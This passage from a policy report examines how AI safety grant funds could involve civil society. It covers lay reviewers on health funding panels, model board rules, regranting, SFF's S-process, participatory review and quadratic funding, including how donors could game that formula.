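Some of PCORI's other 12 awards would probably have changed with scientists alone, though nobody can tell how many. The second stage brought in different scientists as well as patients, and they could read the earlier critiques and then discuss the applications. The systematic review *Peer review of health research funding proposals* interprets the change as a sign of patients' influence, but notes that the study had no comparison group. Experts often disagree with one another even when no patients are involved. The same review describes a Canadian competition in which 11 experienced researchers ranked 32 proposals that pairs of reviewers had also scored. The funding decisions from the two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.36 (1 is perfect agreement and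 0 is what chance would produce).

A later study of many more applications, *Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review*, by Forsythe, Frank and colleagues, covers five PCORI rounds between 2013 and 2015. In those rounds, 254 scientists, 139 patients and 142 other stakeholders assessed 1,312 applications, of which PCORI discussed 663 at panel meetings and funded 121. Applications were more likely to be funded if patients had rated them highly, before the discussion, for their potential to improve care, and the same was true of the other reviewers' ratings. But the scientists' rating of technical merit was the best predictor of final scores, even the scores patients gave. The published version, *Unique Review Criteria and Patient and Stakeholder Reviewers* (2018), reports the same pattern.

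These are correlations, and a proposal that patients liked might have won without their scores because scientists may have liked it too. PCORI's own staff and governors also designed and ran the study. Still, it is evidence against lay reviewers being consistently more lenient or harsher than scientists. On a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst, patients gave an average of 4.2 before discussion and scientists gave 4.9, whereas in the first round patients and stakeholders had appeared more critical than scientists.

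Half the members of PCORI's panels are patients or other stakeholders, a far larger share than on the breast cancer panels, so PCORI's results may not carry over to a fund with only one or two outside reviewers.

A pilot at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gives a clearer example of community review changing which projects won funding. Experts reviewed the proposals first, and then a community committee, whose members had taken an intensive course in peer review, reviewed them for relevance to the public. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that nine projects won funding that the usual method would not have chosen. That number is hard to interpret without the total number of awards, and the pilot took place at a single university. Still, this order is attractive for a technical field because experts have already assessed the proposals that the community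 committee reviews.

The research closest in subject to AI safety is about review panels at Science Foundation Ireland, which funded science, engineering and mathematics until it became part of Research Ireland in 2024. Luo, Ma and Shankar (2021), in *Does the inclusion of non-academic reviewers make any difference*, compared 164 reports from panels that assessed the wider impact of proposals. Panels with non-academic members wrote longer reports and covered a broader and more concrete range of impacts. Abma-Schouten, Gijbels and colleagues (2023) observed ten panel meetings at two Dutch health funders and found that more diverse panels used a wider range of arguments, although scientific arguments still outnumbered those about benefits to society. Both studies examined what panels discussed or wrote, so they can't show whether a panel's membership changed which applications won funding.

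The scoring form may matter as much as who sits on the panel. In *Variability and negligence*, Oxley and Gulbrandsen (2025) observed panels at five funders and found that panels gave little weight to a project's impact on society unless impact was a separate criterion with a fixed weight and the panel scored it together in a structured discussion. Adding a campaigner to a panel will probably change little if the form has no place for the campaigner's judgement.

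Outside reviewers probably change some awards, at least where they make up a large part of the panel. The studies do not show that the changed awards produced better research. They also do not directly cover AI safety, where the outside reviewers might be experts in the subject.

### Whether advocates know enough

Critics are right that most campaigners lack the technical knowledge to judge much of the research on the Alignment Project's agenda. A union officer cannot check a proof in complexity theory, and a short training course won't change that. But the objection does not apply to an independent researcher who has spent years on alignment and lacks only an institution.

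A fund should treat independent researchers and lay representatives differently. CDMRP generally assigns consumers with scientific expertise to panels outside their field, so that they speak as patients rather than as scientists. An AI safety fund that copied this rule would waste independent researchers' expertise. These researchers should score the technical merit of work in their own field on the same terms as academics.

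Health funders have found several ways to limit what lay reviewers are asked to judge. *Conceptual and practical foundations of patient engagement in research* explains that PCORI requires scientists to score all five of its criteria but other reviewers only three: the potential to improve care, the attention to what matters to patients, and the involvement of patients in the research. Cancer Council New South Wales, an Australian charity, separates the work completely, with scientists assessing merit and consumers assessing relevance (*Operationalising a model framework for consumer and community participation*). *From inclusion to independence* adds that funders need realistic expectations of what consumers can contribute. In the Netherlands, de Wit, Teunissen and colleagues (2018) developed a form with a glossary for patient reviewers, described in *Development of a standard form for assessing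 research grant applications*.

Lay reviewers can also notice problems that specialists miss. Forsythe, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Researchers, Patients, and Stakeholders Evaluating Comparative-Effectiveness Research*, analysed 925 survey responses from PCORI's reviewers. Several valued patients' views on whether a study made realistic demands on participants and clinicians. In AI safety, someone who checks automated decisions for a living could tell whether an experiment on human oversight resembles the job.

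About 20 respondents commented that patient and stakeholder reviewers lacked technical expertise, and a third of them were patients or stakeholders themselves. Fewer than ten patients and stakeholders complained that scientists dominated the discussion. People volunteered these comments, so the counts don't measure how common either concern was. More than 80% of each type of reviewer agreed that input from others had influenced their final scores, but the survey was optional and PCORI's staff ran it.

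The National Breast Cancer Coalition accepts part of the objection. NBCCF's *Breast Cancer Advocate Involvement in the Research Process* says that advocates who have the right to take part also have a responsibility to be educated, and the organisation teaches them basic science in an intensive course, Project LEAD. An AI safety fund could expect similar preparation from lay members. It should also keep the scores they give before the panel meets. PCORI's reviewers agreed more closely after discussion, which could mean that they had learned from each other or that some had deferred to the scientists. Comparing scores from before and after discussion would at least show which reviewers changed theirs.

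### Choosing, paying and replacing representatives

A fund that chooses civil-society representatives alone can pick people who will not cause trouble. The Global Fund lets the constituencies choose. The breast cancer programme lets advocacy organisations nominate people, but its contractor screens the nominees. At PCORI, review teams propose advisory panel members and the board votes on them at a public meeting (PCORI, 2013).

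Independent AI safety researchers have no equivalent of a national patients' organisation, so letting only organisations nominate would exclude many of them. A fund could instead accept nominations from any non-profit or from a small group of researchers. It should reserve separate seats for independent researchers and for groups that represent the public, because the two want different things from it.

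An AI safety fund also needs to define precisely who qualifies for a civil-society seat. PCORI's "stakeholders" include industry, insurers and policymakers as well as clinicians. If the fund promised "stakeholder" seats without defining the word, AI companies could fill them.

Unpaid seats favour people whose employers let them do the work in office hours. PCORI trains its reviewers online and pays them for each proposal and panel session, according to *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) needs patient reviewers*. The Rural Health Information Hub's *Become a PCORI Merit Reviewer* (2026) shows that the institute was still recruiting patients and other stakeholders in April. If a reviewer for an AI safety fund spent CDMRP's estimate of 40 hours on preparation and two eight-hour days in meetings, the work would take seven days. At £300 a day, the fund would pay £2,100.

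The first stage of scoring also needs outside reviewers, because the Alignment Project rejected about seven in eight applications at that stage. A civil-society reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each of 800 short applications would need 267 hours, or about 33 working days, which would cost about £10,000. Several people could share the reading.

Video meetings cost less and let people take part from anywhere. The systematic review of peer review describes an American programme whose panels included consumer reviewers and discussed each proposal for an average of 20 minutes by teleconference, compared with 24 minutes in person. Discussion moved 12.7% of proposals across a notional funding line by teleconference and 10.0% in person, so meeting remotely did not seem to make discussion less influential. At another American agency, virtual meetings cost $324 per reviewer per day, compared with $1,314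 in person, but a third of the reviewers said they would not use the virtual system again.

Even brief training can help reviewers score consistently. In a randomised trial described in the same review, an 11-minute video on the US National Institutes of Health's scoring system raised a measure of agreement between reviewers from 0.61 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The participants did not score real proposals. An AI safety fund could also have new reviewers practise on old applications, with the applicants' permission.

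Fixed terms stop representatives from becoming permanent insiders. ZERO Prostate Cancer, a charity that nominates reviewers for CDMRP's prostate cancer programme, says its nominees can serve for three years, not necessarily in a row, and only while they remain involved with the charity and the prostate cancer community. Nominators should be able to replace a representative who stops attending meetings or consulting them. A fund should have to publish its reason for removing a representative, because otherwise it could dismiss one for criticising it.

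### How to recognise a token seat

A fund can give civil society a seat that has almost no effect on its decisions. The clearest sign is that the seat has no vote, unless the fund openly describes the role as advisory. Another sign is that papers arrive late. A representative who receives 200 pages the night before a meeting can't read them properly or consult anyone, while staff and donors may have discussed the drafts for weeks. Consumers in the breast cancer programme, by contrast, have four to six weeks to prepare.

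If a fund doesn't record the reasons for its decisions, no one can tell whether a representative's objections had any effect. The Global Fund's bylaws require minutes of every board decision, but minutes that give only the result would not show this. A useful record would state the objection, the reply and the vote, and would not need to name applicants.

Confidentiality rules can also cut a representative off from other independent researchers. Reviewers should not discuss applications outside the panel, because these may contain unpublished ideas and personal information. But a board member who cannot show other independent researchers a draft eligibility rule can offer only a personal opinion on it. A fund should therefore keep applications confidential but let board members consult those researchers on its draft policies.

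Before accepting a seat, a researcher could ask for the agendas and minutes of the last three meetings, the dates when members received the papers, and an example of a decision that an outside member changed. A fund may lack such an example because it is new or because its members reached agreement informally. If it also refuses to put the voting rule or the deadline for papers in writing, the researcher may achieve more by criticising the fund from outside.

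### Model terms of reference

The following terms assume a selection board of nine, which is closer to what an AI safety fund could manage than the Global Fund's 20. Civil society has three seats, and donors and specialist researchers could share the other six. Changes to the rules of a call need six votes, so the three civil-society members can block them with one ally. Donors could do the same if they held three seats. Awards need only five votes, so that a small minority cannot hold up individual projects.

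A government department may insist that an official make the final decision on public money. The terms allow this but require the official to explain any departure from the board's vote.

> 1. The selection board has nine voting members. Two seats are for independent researchers and one is for an organisation that represents people affected by AI. Employees of governments, AI companies and universities may not hold these three seats.
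> 2. The board needs at least six votes to approve the priorities, eligibility rules, scoring criteria and budget of each call, and at least five to approve awards.
> 3. At least a quarter of the reviewers who score applications at each stage are from civil society. Reviewers score technical merit only in fields they know. All reviewers score public benefit, which has a fixed weight that the fund publishes in the call.
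> 4. Any non-profit, or any three independent researchers with published work on AI safety, may nominate a candidate for a civil-society seat. The nominators for each type of seat elect its members. The fund checks eligibility but does not choose between candidates.
> 5. Members serve for two years and may serve a second term. Each may name an alternate. The nominators may replace a member who misses two meetings in a row. The fund may remove a member only for breaking a published rule, and must give written reasons.
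> 6. The fund pays reviewers and civil-society members £300 a day for training, preparation and meetings, and covers their travel and care costs. It gives new members a mentor and practice in scoring.
> 7. Members receive all papers at least ten working days before a meeting. If papers arrive late, any member may postpone the item once.
> 8. Members keep applications confidential. They may discuss draft priorities, rules and budgets with the people they represent.
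> 9. Within 20 working days of a meeting, the fund publishes the vote on each decision, any written objection and the fund's reply, without identifying unsuccessful applicants. An official who has the final say and departs from the board's vote must publish the reasons.
> 10. All members follow the fund's rules on conflicts of interest.
> 11. After each round, the fund publishes average scores by type of reviewer, before and after discussion, and the number of awards that would have changed without the civil-society scores.

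## Letting independent grantmakers and applicants choose

A civil-society member of a board can still lose every vote, but a donor can go further and let people outside the fund choose the grants. In regranting, named individuals each get a budget to give out as grants. In the S-process, used by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), software combines the judgements of several invited recommenders. In participatory grantmaking, applicants or affected communities score the proposals. AI safety donors already use regranting and the S-process, but most experience with participatory grantmaking comes from other kinds of philanthropy.

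### Regranting at Manifund

Manifund, an American charity that runs a funding platform, started its regranting programme in 2023 with $1.5m from an anonymous donor. It took applications from people who wanted a budget, and anyone with at least $100,000 to donate could nominate their own regrantors. The programme has since made 331 grants worth $5.1m to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant is about $15,000, less than a third of the Alignment Project's minimum of £50,000.

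Manifund raised $2.25m for 2025, offered each regrantor at least $100,000 and suggested grants of $5,000 to $50,000 (Manifund, 2025). *Regranting in 2026* (Manifund, 2026) reports that 13 regrantors gave away about $2m, which averages roughly $154,000 each. For 2026, Manifund planned to start 10 to 15 regrantors on $100,000 each if it could raise another $2m.

A regrantor finds a project, decides what it needs and submits a recommendation, without needing a committee's agreement. Manifund then handles the legal work and the payment, and says the money can arrive less than a week after the recommendation. The regrantor is personally responsible for the quality of the grant, though the charity that holds the money presumably keeps the right to refuse it.

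This arrangement suits people who have no host organisation. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* argues that many of the best grants go to independent researchers, people changing careers and very new organisations, all of whom may lack charity status. A donor using a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity, from which the donor recommends grants) would first have to ask these recipients to find a fiscal sponsor, whereas Manifund can act as the sponsor itself.

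Becoming a regrantor is harder than receiving a regrant. The first ten regrantors for 2025 included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Joel Becker of METR (a non-profit that tests AI models), and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Only Richard Ngo was listed as "Independent". In *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), Manifund says it looks for "taste, dealflow, and hustle", and it puts previous regrantors first among its candidates. Dealflow means hearing about promising projects early, which mostly comes from knowing the right people.

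Manifund also wants employees of AI companies to fund part of their own regranting budgets. This may bring in a lot of money, but donors who choose the grants themselves keep control of where it goes.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says in *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* that its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, designed the S-process (the "S" stands for "simulation") with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka.

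An application first goes to "speculators", people whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen to make small, quick grants. Shapira (2026), a recommender in the 2026 round, counts about 40 speculators, with around $250,000 each. A speculation grant guarantees the applicant a place in the main round. A recommender can also add an application without one, but this is rare.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Applications normally reach evaluation by receiving one, so this figure doesn't measure an applicant's chance of getting a speculation grant.

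Recommenders then read the applications and draw a curve for each one they want to fund. The curve has a starting height (how much good the first dollar would do), an end point (the amount beyond which more money would do no good) and a shape in between. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how far to defer to each.

The software distributes the money in small steps, typically of $1,000. At each step it picks the recommender who ranks highest on the donor's curves, and gives the money to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. That applicant's next dollar is then worth a little less to everyone, and the software repeats the calculation until the money runs out.

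Recommenders see the simulated result, discuss the applications they disagree on most, and revise their curves over several meetings. They can keep revising them until the last meeting ends. The donor makes the final decision and can reject any recommendation.

### A worked example

Suppose a donor has £100,000, three applicants and two recommenders whom the donor trusts equally, so that each directs £50,000 in alternating steps of £1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, every curve is a straight line. If the first pound is worth *v*, and further money is worth nothing beyond *m*, then after an applicant has received *x* from both recommenders together

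value of the next pound = *v*(1 − *x*/*m*)

| Applicant | Recommender 1: first pound (*v*), end point (*m*) | Recommender 2: first pound (*v*), end point (*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| A, a testing non-profit | 10, £50,000 | 5, £100,000 |
| B, a union research group | 8, £40,000 | 3, £30,000 |
| C, a lone mathematician | 0 | 9, £90,000 |

Recommender 1 gives the first £10,000 to A. This lowers the value of another pound to A from 10 to 8, the same as for B, so Recommender 1 splits the remaining £40,000 equally between them. A ends up with £30,000 and B with £20,000, and another pound to either would be worth 4. Recommender 2 gives all £50,000 to C, because another pound to C is always worth at least 4, while another pound to A is worth only 3.5 by the end.

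C therefore gets the most money, even though Recommender 1 thinks the project is worthless. If the donor had ranked the applicants by the average value of their first pound, C would have come last, scoring 4.5, behind A at 7.5 and B at 5.5. An independent researcher with one enthusiastic supporter does much better under this method than with a panel that averages its scores.

Suppose the recommenders then meet, and Recommender 1 points out that C's project is too small to use £90,000. Recommender 2 moves the end point to £45,000 and changes nothing else. When the software runs again, A gets £40,000 and B and C get £30,000 each, to within £1,000. B gains £10,000, although Recommender 2 still gives it nothing, because Recommender 2 now pays for half of A's grant and Recommender 1 has more left to spend on B.

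Doubling the end point from £45,000 to £90,000 raises C's grant from £30,000 to £50,000. The method therefore rewards applicants who can make a credible case for a large budget, and a researcher who asks for only the bare minimum may receive less than that.

The donor can also alter the result without changing the recommenders' figures. If the donor trusted Recommender 1 with £60,000 and Recommender 2 with £40,000, the original curves would give A £35,000, B £25,000 and C £40,000.

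### The 2025 results and the 2026 round

In 2026 SFF is running one main round with three tracks and three smaller rounds on other themes. The Freedom Track concerns concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track concerns using AI to empower people who have little power.

| Part of the 2026 round | Recommenders | Estimated amount |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $10m–$20m |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2m–$4m |
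| Fairness Track | 3 | $2m–$4m |
| Climate change, animal welfare, human self-enhancement | A separate group for each | $2m–$4m each |

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimates a total of $14m to $28m across the three tracks. Shapira expects each of the dozen recommenders to direct $3m to $4m, which would come to at least $36m. The higher figure could be right, because SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the 2025 results show that the fund has exceeded its published estimate in every main round since late 2022.

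SFF planned to announce the main round's results in September 2026 and the others by the end of November. The latest final figures available are for 2025, in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Twelve recommenders recommended $34.3m in funding, against an estimate of $10m to $20m. About $9.7m of this was in matching pledges, which recipients would get only if other people also donated. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% of the money went to work on AI.

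Only three of the nearly 90 grants on the list went directly to universities (Cornell, Oxford and Toronto). They were worth $582,000, or 1.7% of the total. Three others, worth $690,000, were each for research led by a named person (David Lorell, James Payor and John Wentworth). All three had a charity to receive the money, and SFF requires individuals to have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply. Shapira arranged sponsorship for his own project through Manifund in about an hour. Applicants can also use the list to find possible sponsors, since it includes every receiving charity. One of them, Ashgro, received all or part of the money for eight projects.

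About a third of the grants each came entirely from one of the three tracks. AI Safety Camp, for example, received all of its $200,000 from the Freedom Track. This fits the idea that a few supporters are enough, though the other recommenders may have left out some of these applicants only because someone else had already funded them. The "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves, helps applicants whom many people like moderately. It supplied $676,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000.

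SFF had estimated $2m to $4m each for the Freedom and Fairness tracks, but the Freedom recommenders directed $14.0m and the Fairness recommenders $1.8m. Recommenders in any track could fund any application, so projects aimed at fairness still received much more than $1.8m. But the donor decides how far to defer to each recommender, so a group that negotiates for its own track should also ask for a guaranteed minimum.

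### Letting applicants and communities score proposals

Humanity AI, a joint initiative of ten American foundations, comes closest to participatory grantmaking among the large AI funds. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network among its founders. In September 2026 it had an open $10m call for projects in which the people most affected by AI set the goals. The *Open Call for Proposals* offers grants of $75,000 to $1m for up to three years, paid upfront where possible. Individuals need a fiscal sponsor or another charity to act for them.

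The call covers education, work, and the arts and humanities. It excludes projects that are primarily research unless they also advance community leadership and action. A union that wanted to audit a workplace AI system with its members might therefore qualify, but a mathematician working on alignment would not.

Applicants to this call will probably score one another. Humanity AI takes applications through the portal of Lever for Change, a non-profit that runs funding competitions. Lever for Change's *About Open Calls* describes a standard procedure in which other applicants assess every valid application in a "Participatory Review" before it goes to an evaluation panel. Humanity AI could have agreed a different procedure, so applicants should check before they plan their time.

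The best-documented version is the MacArthur Foundation's 100&Change, a competition for a single grant of $100m. Each applicant scores five other applications on whether they are impactful, evidence-based, feasible, durable and just, and gives each an overall mark out of 100. The expert judges later use the same five criteria. An algorithm adjusts the scores for differences in how harshly reviewers mark, then ranks all the applications.

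In some competitions, this ranking affects which applications advance. Racial Equity 2030 used it to decide which applications its expert panel would see. A selection committee then considered the panel's top scorers, so applicants helped narrow the field but did not choose the winners.

The evidence on whether applicant review works comes from general philanthropy, mostly from the organisations that run it, and does not show that applicants pick better projects than experts do. The MacArthur Foundation added applicant review after judges in the first round of 100&Change complained of spending time on proposals that had no chance, according to Molyneaux, a vice president of Lever for Change. The foundation then surveyed its judges, but it had introduced a screening questionnaire at the same time as applicant review, so the survey cannot separate their effects. The foundation reports that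 in a later round, 259 judges still had 500 applications to read after applicant and administrative review. Devex's *Unlocking philanthropic capital* relays Lever for Change's claim that applicants often value applicant review more than any other stage because of the comments they receive.

Communities can also help choose projects without being applicants. Not-Equal, a publicly funded British research network on social justice and digital technology, recruited a panel of citizens for its first funding call. Not-Equal's *Community Panel* explains that the citizens set their own criteria, such as whether a project responded to a community's needs, and took part in the final selection of research projects. This is a closer precedent for AI safety than a $100m philanthropic prize because it concerned research into digital technology.

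### Speed, openness and personal networks

| | Regranting | S-process | Applicant review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Under a week at best | About a month for most speculation grants once approved; six to eight months for a full round | Months, with several stages |
| Unknown applicants | Nobody has to read their request | Recommenders at least skim each application with a speculation grant | Several people read every valid application |
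| Accountability | Named regrantors, published reasons | Published amounts; some recommenders stay anonymous | Shared among many scorers |
| Dependence on networks | High | Moderate to high | Low when choosing whom to fund |

Regranting is fast because one person decides. That person will usually fund people they already know or can easily check, so a stranger with a good idea depends on a regrantor answering their email. The largest grant of Manifund's 2025 cycle, for example, was $200,000 to Forethought, an established research group that had also won $103,000 from SFF.

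SFF accepts applications all year, which is better for applicants it doesn't already know. But SFF and the donor choose the recommenders, and Shapira reports that speculators and recommenders who pick well get bigger budgets later. If later recommenders decide what counts as a good pick, a speculator's safest choice is a project those recommenders will already have heard of. Three of the 12 recommenders in 2025 were anonymous, which protects them from lobbying but prevents outsiders from seeing which circles they belong to.

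Applicant review depends least on personal connections, but it reproduces any imbalance among the applicants. In the earlier hypothetical figures for the Alignment Project, universities sent 600 of the 800 applications. If each application got five reviews from randomly chosen applicants, universities would write nearly four of them on average. A fund correcting a bias towards universities would have to weight the scores by type of applicant or reserve some reviews for civil-society applicants to write.

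It also moves the work of reviewing onto people who mostly won't get a grant. If 800 applicants each read five full proposals, at two hours per proposal, they would spend 8,000 hours in total, or 1,000 working days, worth £300,000 at £300 a day. The 740 unsuccessful applicants would do most of this work and receive only comments on their own proposals, which is still more than the Alignment Project's unsuccessful applicants received.

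### Do AI safety funders need scoring rubrics?

Regrantors, SFF's recommenders and the staff of most philanthropic AI safety funds can rely on their own judgement. In mid-2025 the head of an American AI policy group published a long criticism of this. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF had all turned the group down. The group had since run out of money and stopped work, so its head had an obvious grievance, but also had five years' experience running public grant competitions with written scoring rubrics.

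The critic's main complaint was that nobody could tell why these funders chose one AI policy group over another. The rejection letters contained no scores or benchmarks. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but weighed them "holistically", and its letter mentioned three at most. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a lead assessor scored each application from −5 to +5, colleagues could add their own scores, and the average had to pass a threshold, at one point 2.9. But the fund had no written criteria for these scores. One SFF recommender admitted to relying mainly on the opinions of people in Washington.

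The critic proposed that funders publish weighted criteria and score each application against them, but let staff overrule the result if they explained why. The critic also wanted funders to hire people with experience of mainstream grantmaking, since almost all existing staff had learned the job inside the effective altruism movement, the philanthropic community from which much of AI safety funding grew.

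The critic showed the five funders a draft, and several people sent corrections. In separate exchanges with the critic, some grantmakers defended informal judgement. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-run fund had formal criteria, and said the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Another had once wanted to estimate how far each grant would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but came to think this was too hard to do well. A grantmaker also warned that applicants would pursue targets at the expense of useful work. For example, an advocacy group judged on its meetings with politicians could hold many useless meetings.

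The American patient-centred research institute PCORI scores applications on five formal criteria, and the Alignment Project told applicants which criteria they had to pass, so the claim that no well-run fund has formal criteria is hard to defend. The worry about targets is more serious. The critic's own field was homeless shelters, where beds are easy to count, but nobody can count progress on alignment in the same way. The poor agreement between reviewers in the Canadian health competition also suggests that a rubric would not make reviewers agree.

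Still, a published rubric lets outsiders challenge weights they otherwise wouldn't know about. If a fund gives academic publications 30% of the marks, for example, a campaign group can object to that figure. SFF's curves only partly allow this kind of challenge, because they record how much a recommender values a project but not why.

A fund could keep numerical scores and show some of the reasons behind them by asking reviewers to estimate a project's value and its chances of success separately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes a method for science funding that multiplies the value each milestone would add by the chance of reaching it, then adds up the results. A project with a 50% chance of a result worth 4 points, and a 10% chance of a further result worth 20, would score 2 + 2 = 4. The estimates might well be wrong, but an applicant could see whether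 the reviewer doubted the idea's value or the team's chances.

### What a public fund would have to change

In Britain, Parliament gives ministers the power to make grants, and officials use it on their behalf. A department can take advice from anyone, but it generally cannot hand the decision to a private person unless legislation allows it. The department's accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, answers to Parliament for the spending.

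Regranting could fit these rules in two ways. The simpler is for regrantors to recommend small grants and for an official to approve them. The official must be free to refuse, because a promise to approve everything would in effect give regrantors the decision. DSIT could set a deadline of five working days and require written reasons for a refusal. It would also need a short agreement for individuals, which could be based on ARIA's letter. A trial that gave five independent regrantors £100,000 each would cost less than 2% of the £27m that the Alignment Project raised.

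Alternatively, the department could give one grant to a non-profit that regrants the money under its own procedures. The non-profit would need permission to make dozens of small grants, and a limit on its liability under DSIT's standard agreement if the department asked for repayment. The British guarantee for Horizon Europe projects would have to stop excluding "financial support to third parties". Private donors face no such obstacle, and the OpenAI Foundation this year opened a $50m fund for community organisations to some regranting bodies (*Committing to communities*, 2026).

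The S-process would probably need no new law if officials treated its output as advice, much as SFF's donor does. But unsuccessful applicants can challenge a public decision in court, and an official whose only defence was a curve would be in a weak position. The department would therefore have to publish its criteria in the call, ask recommenders for brief written reasons, and explain on record any departure from the simulated result. It would also struggle to promise recommenders anonymity, because the Freedom of Information Act could oblige it to name them. Several departments or donors could share one set of recommenders, but each would still have to approve its own grants.

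Applicant review requires the least legal change, provided that the scores only guide a shortlist and an official can add a strong application that the scores left out. The fund would have to say in its call that competitors will read the proposals, which may put off companies and anyone with an unpublished idea. It would also have to bar applicants from scoring direct rivals. If the fund made reviewing compulsory, it should let small organisations charge the hours to their grant if they win, and pay them a fixed fee if they don't. AISI's cost rules would have to allow grantees to charge those hours, and the fund would need a separate budget for the fees.

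## Matching formulas, lotteries and reserved shares

Regrantors, recommenders and applicants who review each other choose projects on their own judgement, but a fund can also adopt a rule that leaves less to judgement. In quadratic funding, a formula divides the money according to how many people donate to each project and how much they give. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject weak applications and the fund picks at random among many of the others. A reserved share is a fixed part of a fund that only a named class of recipients can receive. Most of the evidence on these rules comes from cryptocurrency communities, the humanities and humanitarian aid.

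### The quadratic funding formula

An ordinary matching scheme might add £1 for every £1 donated, so one rich donor attracts as much as a hundred small ones. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a formula that gives more to projects with many supporters. If a project's donors give *c*₁, *c*₂, … *c*ₙ, then

project's total = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

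The sponsor pays the difference between this total and what the donors gave. Suppose three AI safety projects each raise £100, and the sponsor has £5,000.

| Project | Donations | Sum of square roots | Total under the formula | Ideal match | Match from £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a shared testing tool | 100 of £1 | 100 | £10,000 | £9,900 | £4,853 |
| B, a workplace study | 4 of £25 | 20 | £400 | £300 | £147 |
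| C, a mathematician's proof | 1 of £100 | 10 | £100 | £0 | £0 |

The ideal matches add up to £10,200, so the sponsor pays 49% of each. Buterin and colleagues propose the same adjustment for a sponsor with a fixed budget.

The formula is meant to solve the free-rider problem. When 100 people would benefit from a project, each has a reason to give little and hope the others pay. Quadratic funding offsets this by matching small donations from large groups very generously. With full matching, an extra penny from one of A's donors raises A's total by about £1, while an extra penny from C's only donor raises C's total by a penny. A self-interested donor to A will therefore keep giving until another pound for the project is worth only 1p to them. At that point, another pound is worth £1 to the 100 donors together, so the project has the right amount of money.

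Buterin and colleagues prove that this works for other mixes of donors too, if each donor acts alone, cares only about their own benefit and ignores the cost to the sponsor. If the sponsor can pay only 49% of each match, projects with many donors get too little, and an extra pound would bring their donors about £2 of benefit.

These assumptions fit some AI safety projects much better than others. A hundred researchers who use the same testing tool benefit from it themselves. But the formula counts only people who donate, and most of those who would benefit from preventing a disaster will never hear of the fund. The formula also treats the lone mathematician in project C very differently than the S-process would, since there one enthusiastic recommender was enough to win the largest grant.

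Small groups of independent researchers could get more by raising money for a joint project, though they would then have to agree on how to divide the money. If A's supporters split into two projects with 50 donors each, the formula would give each project £2,500, so together they would get half as much as A.

### Fake donors, collusion and popularity

The formula is easy to cheat if the sponsor cannot tell whether each donor is a different person. Suppose C's donor opens 100 accounts and gives £1 from each. C's donations now look the same as A's, so each gets a match of £2,463. C's match has risen from nothing to almost half the pool and A's has fallen by about half, although C's donor has given no more money than before.

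Buterin and colleagues give the example of a sponsor who pays 10% of the ideal match. Someone who poses as 20 people and gives *x* in each name pays 20*x* and gets back 40*x*. They leave out the unmatched part of the donations, which would raise the amount returned to 58*x*, so the danger is greater than their example suggests.

Fake accounts also threaten quadratic voting, a related method in which a person's votes equal the square root of what they spend. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates the cost of taking over votes in several cryptocurrency organisations. For Uniswap, an attacker with many accounts would need about $75,000 under quadratic voting, roughly 4,000 times less than if votes were proportional to money. The estimates apply to voting systems without reliable identity checks, whereas a research fund could check its donors' identities.

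Gitcoin, which distributes grants by a quadratic rule, asks users to link social media accounts and pay a small amount in digital tokens. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) notes that real people can still collude after passing these checks. For example, when each voter has a fixed budget, two voters who support different projects can agree to split their budgets between both. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) calculates that this raises the voting power behind each project by about 41% (a factor of √2).

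Buterin and colleagues point out that members of a colluding group have a reason to cheat each other. In their example, 100 people each give $1,000 to a project that secretly shares its money among them, and each profits by $9,000. A member who gives nothing but still takes a share makes $801 more. This incentive would break up many schemes, but it is weaker if the organiser can see who paid or can punish those who didn't.

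Some coordination would be legal. If 1,000 employees of an AI company each gave £1 to a non-profit that the company liked, the ideal match would be £999,000. If the non-profit joined the three projects above, it would take about £4,949 of the £5,000 pool. Every donor would be a real person giving their own money. A campaign group with a large mailing list could do the same, and either result would be weak evidence of the research's quality.

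Buterin and colleagues recommend identity checks, audits of small groups that receive large matches, and fines much larger than the likely gain from fraud. They also suggest letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, which would discourage fraud but could let a company's supporters take money away from its critics. A sponsor can approve projects before they join the scheme. It could also cap each project's share of the pool, which limits both the damage from collusion and the reward for genuine support.

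In AI safety, the best use for quadratic funding is probably a small pool for shared software, data and teaching materials. Researchers know which of these they use, and Buterin and colleagues list open-source software among the intended applications of quadratic funding. The fund could accept donations only from people it has identified as working in the field. That would make fraud harder, but someone would have to decide who qualifies, and that could again exclude independent researchers.

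### How a partial lottery works

In a partial lottery, reviewers first reject applications that are not good enough, then select the few that are clearly the best. The funder draws lots among those in between until the money runs out.

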